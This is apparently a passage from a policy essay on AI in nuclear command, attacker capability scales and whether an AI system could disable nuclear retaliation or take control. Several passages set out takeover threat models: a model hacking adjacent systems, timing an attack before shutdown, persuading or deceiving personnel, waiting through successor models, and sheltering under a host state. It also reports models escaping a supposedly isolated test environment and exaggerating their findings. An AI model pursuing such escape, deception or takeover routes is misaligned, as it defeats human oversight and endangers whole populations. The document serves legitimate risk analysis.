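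An installed model could also try to hack neighbouring systems by looking for flaws in them, and it would already be inside the air gap. Because military systems are linked, the model's permissions on one server matter even to units that never use it. No public report describes a military model deliberately working against its users in this way, but that is only mildly reassuring because most of these deployments are recent and secret.

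Some of the new uses affect what can cross the network's boundary. In October 2026 the Pentagon started a trial of AI for managing how it classifies and handles sensitive information (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026)). According to the memo behind the trial, outdated procedures have caused "dysfunction". People make plenty of mistakes in this work, and software might make fewer. But if staff accepted the model's labels without reading the files, those labels would in effect determine which secrets could leave the network.

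### Advice, warning and launch authority

AI could enter nuclear command in three roles. In decision support, a model summarises information or drafts options for commanders. In warning analysis, software helps judge whether a sensor has detected a missile. The third role would be launch authority, the president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne, who studies war and AI at King's College London, told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists.

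US Strategic Command has embraced the first of these roles. In October 2024, its commander said that advanced AI provides "decision advantage" and improves deterrence, but insisted that AI must never make the decisions. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "integral" to the command's mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. Both remarks on the benefits appear in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball. Correll has also said that autonomous systems need to work together with human control, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

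"Integral" may overstate how much AI is used inside NC3. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Their only nuclear example is defending NC3 against cyberattack. Both descriptions could be accurate if Strategic Command mostly uses AI for the analysis that surrounds nuclear decisions. That analysis still shapes what a commander believes before anyone calls the president.

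Publicly known work on AI for missile warning is at an earlier stage. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting the sensor data. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project is known to contribute to the warnings that would reach a president.

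### The American law and the statement with China

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 was the first American law on AI in nuclear command. It states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and names three: the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, sets no test for compliance. The section's title calls it a "Sense of Congress", which usually means an opinion rather than an enforceable duty, but the text also declares a national policy.

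The law permits AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation, as Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. If a model wrongly reported an attack and the president believed it and ordered a launch, people would still have taken every action that the third safeguard requires.

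The next year's act, for fiscal 2026, does not seem to have tightened this. LawAI, a legal research organisation, lists five important AI provisions in it, including a framework for assessing models and security requirements for AI systems the Pentagon buys. None is specific to nuclear command, though the list is selective and could omit a minor clause. The general provisions might matter more in practice, since a rule that every model be tested would cover those that advise nuclear commanders.

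In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted that the American provision follows the same principle. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such an agreement, call it a valuable first step. The agreement is a political statement by two of the nine nuclear-armed states, and it does not define control or give either government a way to check what the other has installed.

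### Whether AI advice weakens human control

Supporters of AI in warning systems can point to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which came from faulty computers and not from the sensors. Agahi suggests that AI could spot unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. Such a program might have flagged NORAD's faulty chip in 1980, though officers caught that error without one. AI could also help defenders notice intruders in NC3 by detecting small changes in traffic that a person might overlook.

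Even a very accurate program could raise false alarms. American satellites once recorded about 7,800 infrared events a year that were not missile launches. If a program mistook one in every thousand of those for a launch, it would raise about eight false alarms a year. Nobody has ever observed a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the program to recognize one using simulations.

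Critics worry more about people being unable to question an AI's output than about an AI launching missiles. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that leaders need it to keep up. Kimball makes a similar point about speed and extends it to the war plans a president would choose from.

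Relying on AI could also undo the protection that comes from checking one kind of sensor against another. If the same model interprets data from both satellites and radars, an error in the model could make them appear to agree. An officer who phoned a radar site for confirmation might then hear the same mistake from someone reading it off a screen.

Conventional war offers suggestive evidence. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as a warning about acting on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. Armed forces have made such errors without AI, as when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the CIA blamed outdated maps. AI sped up targeting in Iran, and faster targeting leaves less time to find an old map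 or a wrong label.

In an experiment that bears on the quality of the advice, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games, mostly as battlefield strikes. The models never chose any of the eight options for backing down, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. They were also good at saying one thing and doing another. A 2024 Stanford study had found earlier models similarly ready to escalate.

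These results are a poor guide to how an AI military adviser would behave. The models were playing leaders in a game with no real victims, newer ones have since replaced them, and 21 games is a small sample. But an officer who asked one of these models for options in a crisis might have received a list that favoured force, and might not have realised it.

The two sides are partly discussing different uses of AI. A program that warns officers about a failing sensor gives them another reason to doubt an alarm, and it is hard to see how that weakens their control. The critics have the better case about programs that condense every source into a single assessment, because these remove reasons for doubt and a president with a few minutes to decide could not go back to the raw data. Neither side has much direct evidence, which would have to come from comparing how trained warning officers perform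 with and without the software.

### Fail-safe reviews and tests of human control

Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately, but Williams doubts that either assumption holds for AI. She adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert. It would also have to repeat the review often, because a report on one model is of limited use once the military has replaced it.

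The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) calls for security agreements between states that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Narrow requirements are easier to test than "a human decides." For example, a government could require warning crews to show that they can do their job with the AI switched off, or forbid one model from interpreting two sensors that are supposed to check each other.

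It could also insert false warnings into exercises and count how many the officers reject. Suppose crews rejected nine out of ten when they worked alone, but only six out of ten when a model labeled the warnings as real. People would have made every decision in both cases, but the model would have quadrupled the share of false warnings they accepted, from one in ten to four in ten. Exercises already include simulated attacks, so the test would not need new equipment. However, governments would probably classify the results, and a rival would have little reason to believe a summary. Neither section 1638 nor the statement with China requires such a test.

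## How capable an attacker would have to be

Whether a network can keep attackers out depends on who is attacking. Security specialists therefore grade attackers by the money, people and time they have. Two American scales are the most useful here, although both were designed with human hackers in mind.

### Two scales of attacker

The older scale, in the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), has six tiers. Tier I attackers use malicious code that other people wrote, and Tier II attackers can write their own tools for publicly known flaws. Tier III attackers find flaws that nobody has reported. Tier IV attackers do the same in larger, well-funded criminal or state-run teams. Tier V states create new flaws by tampering with products during design, manufacture or delivery. Tier VI states add spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access,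 and can run many such operations at once. The board estimated that the top two tiers take billions of dollars and years of work. It thought only a few countries had reached them, including the United States, China and Russia.

A Soviet operation from the Cold War illustrates what attackers in the top tiers can do. Between 1976 and 1984, 16 altered IBM typewriters ended up in the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. A part inside each one transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped them off. Even then, recovering the typewriters and finding the altered part took months and about 25 NSA engineers with X-ray equipment. The Soviet Union could do this partly because it ran the customs checkpoints where its agents inserted the devices, and an AI system has no such control, however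 good its code is.

The tiers are rough. The board put the software behind the 2008 infection of American military networks in Tier IV, although it came from a worm that Symantec had rated a very low risk. Capable attackers also prefer the simplest method that will work, because it lets them hide among ordinary criminals and keep their best techniques secret. A single attack may therefore reveal little about what the attacker could have done.

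RAND put numbers on its own scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept the same five levels of "operational capacity", or OC. Each level describes roughly the most that one operation can draw on:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
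|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with some expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
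| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The Defense Science Board's scale measures the cost of becoming a top-tier attacker, while RAND's measures the cost of a single operation. A state that already has the tools and people pays much less for each further attack than for the first.

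RAND's study describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed much more about what attackers at the three lower levels could do than about the top two. Many of those with national security backgrounds said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, which is the part that matters most for an attack on nuclear command.

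AI changes the table's column for labour far more than the one for starting access. A thousand people working for three years put in 3,000 years of labour. A company that could run many thousands of copies of a capable model might match that in months, or less if the copies worked faster than people. But copying a model does not produce legal cover, a listening post or an agent who got a job in a foreign ministry ten years ago. An AI system might therefore have as much labour as an OC5 operation but no more starting access than an OC1 amateur.

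The attacker would also have to do more at once than states usually attempt. The Defense Science Board thought that a Tier VI attacker with enough time could probably get into almost any target, and that the ability to run many such operations concurrently distinguishes this tier. According to RAND, the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 includes only the handful of operations they care about most. If disarming each of the nine nuclear-armed states took one OC5 operation, disarming all of them would take up to $9 billion and 9,000 specialists. Large companies can afford the money, but finding nine such teams, each with years of prepared access to a different country's most secret systems, would be much harder.

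### What each goal requires

An attacker's chances also depend on its goal. The table ranks five goals by difficulty, and its entries are judgements based on the public record.

| Goal | Access | Secret knowledge | Duration | Simultaneity | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal money or computing power | Internet, stolen passwords or an insider | Little | Until the victim cannot get it back | One victim at a time | Yes, often |
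| Disrupt one military unit | A network, product or device the unit uses; sometimes physical presence | The unit's equipment and software versions | Hours to days | One unit and its backups | Yes, in American tests; in war, hackers cut off a satellite service that Ukraine's army used as a backup |
| Delay one state's response | Several command, warning or communication networks | How its backups work and when officers switch to them | Minutes to days, depending on how the attacker uses the time | Main networks and some backups | Perhaps; American commanders credit cyber and space operations with this in Iran, alongside heavy bombing |
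| Prevent one nuclear state's retaliation | Every route to every usable weapon, or the weapons themselves | Launch procedures, spare routes, what crews do without orders | As long as any weapon is usable, which can mean months for a submarine | Every path to retaliation | No publicly known case |
| Prevent all nuclear states' retaliation | The same in nine countries | Nine sets of secrets, some almost unknown to outsiders | Until no state can or will respond | Every path in every state | No |

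The largest jump in required capability is between delaying a response and preventing one. Breaking something important is enough to cause a delay, but an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation fails if one submarine can still fire. Disruption can be fairly easy. The Defense Science Board reported that small red teams, working for a few days with tools from the internet, typically did so much damage in exercises that organisers had to restart the exercises without the hacking. Those exercises took place before 2013, and testers have since found American networks harder to enter.

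To prevent retaliation, an attacker must defeat the best-protected forces, and a state can afford to protect a few forces very well. The board judged that defending every American system against the top tiers of attackers would cost too much. It proposed keeping a small part of the conventional force, such as 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, separate from everything else. A state that did this could lose the use of most of its aircraft and still strike back. But the board also reported that most American nuclear systems had never been assessed end to end against a top-tier cyberattack. Congress has since required yearly assessments, but their results are secret.

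The board still expected deterrence to hold, because the only attackers in the top tiers were states with a lot to lose, and it was confident that the United States could identify them. An AI system might have the same skills but have less to lose and be harder to identify. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), by three researchers with ties to Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that a rogue AI would have different motives from human enemies and might be impossible to threaten.

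### The arithmetic of stopping everyone

Suppose that each of the nine nuclear-armed states has five independent paths to retaliation, and that an attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each one. To prevent all retaliation, the attacker has to block all 45 paths, and the chance of that is 0.9^45, or about 0.9%. For a 90% chance of blocking them all, the attacker would need about a 99.8% chance on each path, because 0.998^45 is roughly 0.9.

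These inputs are invented. Outsiders don't know how many independent paths any state has, and the number surely differs between the United States and North Korea. The result also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. If the chance of success on each path rose from 90% to 99%, the overall chance would rise from 0.9% to about 64%. The calculation shows that a very good attacker would have poor odds, but it doesn't rule out success by one far better than any known today.

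The odds change even more if the paths share a weakness. Let c be the probability that a single flaw defeats all 45 paths, and p the chance of blocking each path separately if there is no such flaw. The attacker's total chance is then c + (1 − c)p^45. With c at 0.3 and p at 0.9, the total is about 31%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw would more than double the attacker's chance, from 0.9% to 1.9%. An attacker would probably do better to look for one shared flaw than to improve 45 separate attacks.

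That flaw would have to exist in all nine states. Suppose instead that each state, independently of the others, had a 30% chance of an internal flaw that defeated its five paths. The attacker would then have about a 71% chance of succeeding against each state but only about a 5% chance against all nine. Rival governments try not to depend on one another's equipment, but they may still share commercial chips, software or AI models.

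The paths could also be linked in a way that helps the defenders, because a government that discovered the attack early could warn the others, which could disconnect networks, send submarines to sea or put crews on alert. Each remaining path would then be harder to block. An attacker could limit this by striking everywhere within minutes, but it would then have no chance to learn from the first attacks before launching the rest.

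### Why nobody can rehearse on the real target

Engineers normally show that something works 99.8% of the time by testing it. To be 95% confident of that figure, they need about 1,500 trials in a row without a failure. An attacker planning to disable a secret military system cannot run even a few full trials on the system itself.

A trial would give the attack away if the defenders noticed it. Even if they did not, it might show only that the malware was in place and could reach its controller, not that it would stop a real launch order, because governments do not send those in peacetime. Much of a nuclear command system has never done its main job, whereas Stuxnet's target did much the same work every day.

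The attacker would therefore have to practise on an incomplete replica. If the real system had a spare radio link that the replica lacked, 1,500 successful trials would not reveal it. More computing power would allow more trials, but the link would be missing from those too. Human behaviour is especially hard to copy, because an officer who loses contact with headquarters might follow the manual, telephone a friend at another base or do nothing.

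Secrecy is not complete, however. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2013 that the Pentagon and its contractors had suffered "staggering losses" of design information. Some of it concerned how forces operate in practice, including which processes are automatic and which are controlled by people. An AI system could combine stolen files with public contracts, budgets and job advertisements far more thoroughly than a team of analysts could. This would give it a better replica, but it still could not check which details were wrong or out of date.

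This uncertainty might or might not deter an AI system, depending on its alternatives. A system that expected to grow stronger would have reason to wait, but one that expected its developers to shut it down the next day might attack at odds no general would accept.

### What AI can do now

AI has an advantage on problems whose answers are easy to check. Generous and colleagues give the example of searching for faster ways to factor large numbers, which could break some codes. A team of half a dozen experts might spend about a million dollars on one promising idea that is unlikely to work. AI agents could produce and test a thousand new methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so they would be worth using even if each attempt had a tiny chance of success.

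Recent work in cryptography supports this. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used their model Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, and the model found it in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years. The model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to Paganini's *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (2026), the improved attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous one. Neither result affects any system in use.

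Other models can do similar work. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that researchers released that month, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between 6 and 12 of the full-strength schemes in the second tier (The Hacker News, 2026). Checking the results can still be slow, even in mathematics. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that one of Anthropic's results was correct.

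These results matter for military networks because encryption separates secret traffic from other traffic on shared cables and satellites. A practical attack on a widely used cipher could be the kind of shared flaw that the calculation above treats as c. Nobody has published such an attack against full-strength AES, but the HAWK result weakens the argument that a design must be sound because experts have studied it for years.

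Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested hacking more directly in July 2026. They compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model due to be released for public download, with the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 managed none.

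The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI uses such networks to see whether a model can sustain a long attack, which tests of single skills don't measure. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two strongest completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, respectively. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once. Stronger models have appeared since, so today's best scores are probably higher.

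The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a way through existed. The models also started with access to the network, which is the hardest thing to get on an isolated one. On the other hand, the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and once anyone can download such a model, no company can withdraw it.

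AI has also broken into real systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organisations and left an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work to it. They succeeded against only a few. The model often exaggerated its findings or made them up, so people had to check its work. Such errors would be especially damaging in an attack that nobody could rehearse, because the attacker would have to rely on the model's report that everything was ready.

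In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several models it was testing with reduced safeguards had reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had believed the test environment was isolated, but the models obtained credentials and found a previously unknown flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's inadequate isolation and reject the idea that the models had "gone rogue", since they were following their instructions. The cause may matter less to armed forces than that a leading AI company was wrong about which of its own systems were isolated.

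Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect. They add that the known campaigns exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and conclude that AI does not yet give attackers access to systems with sound basic security. That is a fair description of most attacks so far, but it fits the Hugging Face incident badly, because basic security does not protect against a flaw that nobody knows about.

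### What these results leave out

The tests are good evidence that AI reduces the labour and skill an attacker needs. Leading models can already do much of the work of attackers in the Defense Science Board's Tiers III and IV, who find new flaws and write code to exploit them. The models can also work on many targets at once. In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt on a simulated company network at about £65. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost £650,000, which is within the budget of an OC3 crime syndicate.

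The tests provide much less evidence about attacks on secret designs. The flaws in Chrome were in software that anyone can download and study, and HAWK's designers had published every detail. A model could not search a missile control system's code for mistakes without first stealing the code, which might itself require breaking into an isolated network.

The tests also leave out physical access. Many known ways into an isolated system involve a person carrying, installing or repairing something. An AI system could hire or deceive such a person, but that takes different skills from the ones these tests measure. The tests let models retry after failing, whereas an attack on all nuclear forces would have to work on the first attempt. Even a 70% success rate against undefended networks is far below the 99.8% in the calculation.

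AI may be coming closer to Tier V by another route. Attackers at that level influence products during design, which used to mean placing an agent in a company or bribing an engineer. Companies now use AI models to write much of their software. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that code from users with little programming skill is entering company systems, and that attackers have begun planting malicious code in the shared libraries that AI tools draw on. A model that wrote code for a military supplier would already be taking part in the design. Reviewers might catch a deliberate flaw, but they would have to find it among many accidental ones.

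### RAND's study of extinction

All these obstacles concern an AI system that has to overcome armed forces. In 2025 a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked the more extreme question of whether AI could kill everyone. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team then tried to disprove this by considering scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

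The team judged nuclear weapons the least likely of the three to cause extinction. Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they expected some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. They were more worried about disease. A germ that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, but a combination of germs might kill nearly everyone if the AI could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. An AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by secretly arranging the production of a few hundred million tons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. The team thought all of these scenarios would be immensely difficult to bring about and that none could happen by accident.

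Critics reply that RAND's study should have started with an AI system that already controlled humanity. Such a system would have no deadline, and it could order some people to build weapons for use against others. It might also control the isolated communities and international monitors that protect people in RAND's scenarios. The reply is persuasive about extinction, because an AI in that position would not face most of the obstacles that RAND identified. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which armed forces might prevent.

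We also can't infer much from RAND's finding on nuclear weapons about whether hacking could prevent their use. An attacker would have to defeat negative control to launch a country's weapons and positive control to prevent their launch. An AI system that could do one would not necessarily be able to do the other.

### Attacking a society instead of its army

An AI system could do enormous damage without controlling any missiles. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University argue that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own. States would use these agents to threaten one another's electricity, fuel and water, and may release them before they are reliable. Small states might also want them as a substitute for nuclear weapons, set to retaliate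 automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from its networks.

The danger in this account is that the weapon escapes its owner's control. A rogue tank soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither and can copy itself. The agents would not have to be superintelligent. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar went through the seven stages of a typical cyberattack and found that existing AI tools could already handle most of them separately. The tools were weakest at the last stage, in which the attacker decides what to do inside the target and does it. No such weapon was publicly known to be in use at the time. The later tests on simulated networks suggest that models have become better at linking the stages, though still not against active defenders.

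The Defense Science Board had imagined a similar disaster. It wrote that a reversible attack on civilian systems might have effects like those of a power cut lasting a few days. But if the attack destroyed pumps, generators and control equipment, rebuilding could take months or years, and the government might lose control of the country.

However, if a government lost control, an AI system would not automatically gain it. An army without mains electricity would still have fuel stocks, generators and weapons for a while, and its officers would be trying to find out who was responsible. The AI would also be damaging the grid that its own servers need, unless it had prepared another supply. Dubber and Lazar want states to keep manual backups for essential services, which would limit the damage even if every digital defence failed. These backups cost money even in years when nobody needs them.

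### Persuasion, patience and trust

An AI system might avoid fighting armed forces altogether, for example by persuading people to help it. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss experiment in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than human persuaders did. Bengio and colleagues conclude more cautiously that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. Either level of persuasiveness would be a security concern, because an AI can approach thousands of people at once.

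Changing someone's opinion in an online discussion is much easier than getting an officer to commit treason, though. The officer would face prison and works with colleagues who might report any odd request, and nuclear procedures require at least two people to act together. Persuasion seems more likely to work on people who don't realize what they are doing, such as a technician who believes an instruction came from headquarters. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about protecting AI companies' secrets ranked human methods such as bribery and casual questioning as their greatest concern. But a careless conversation can be enough to leak a secret, whereas sabotaging a weapon usually requires somebody to do something and then keep quiet about it.

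An AI could wait for better opportunities. The United States formally began building the first of its new Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. The Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could find weaknesses in such systems faster than governments can fix them. They suggest preparing a wide variety of other ways to strike back, though they admit that this could start an arms race.

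Waiting has drawbacks for the AI too. Developers replace their models often, and the Pentagon removed Claude from its networks in just over seven months. A ten-year plan would probably have to pass through many successive models, all of which would need to share its aims and keep it secret. Meanwhile, other AI systems would be helping defenders look for flaws. Waiting would suit an AI that could be confident its successors would continue the plan, but nobody knows whether such an AI exists.

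People might also hand over power willingly. Dubber and Lazar describe an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that "gradual disempowerment" is more likely than a sudden takeover. As AI outperforms people in more jobs, companies and governments come to depend on it, and institutions that no longer need human workers have less reason to serve human interests. Armed forces would keep functioning and obeying lawful orders, but AI systems would increasingly shape those orders, and there might never be an attack to respond to.

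Dubber and Lazar complain that such accounts are too vague to guide action. They have a point, because it is hard to say what evidence would show that the process had gone too far. But the process would be slow enough to give people time to object. Governments can take back authority from a machine much more easily than they can recover from a war, at least until they depend on the machine so heavily that switching it off would do serious harm.

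An AI system could also seek the protection of a single nuclear-armed state. It would not have to disarm anyone, because other governments would hesitate to bomb data centres on that state's territory. They could still impose sanctions, hack the machines or shut down copies elsewhere. The host government could also cut the power, so the AI would have to remain useful to it or gain enough influence that nobody there would order the shutdown.
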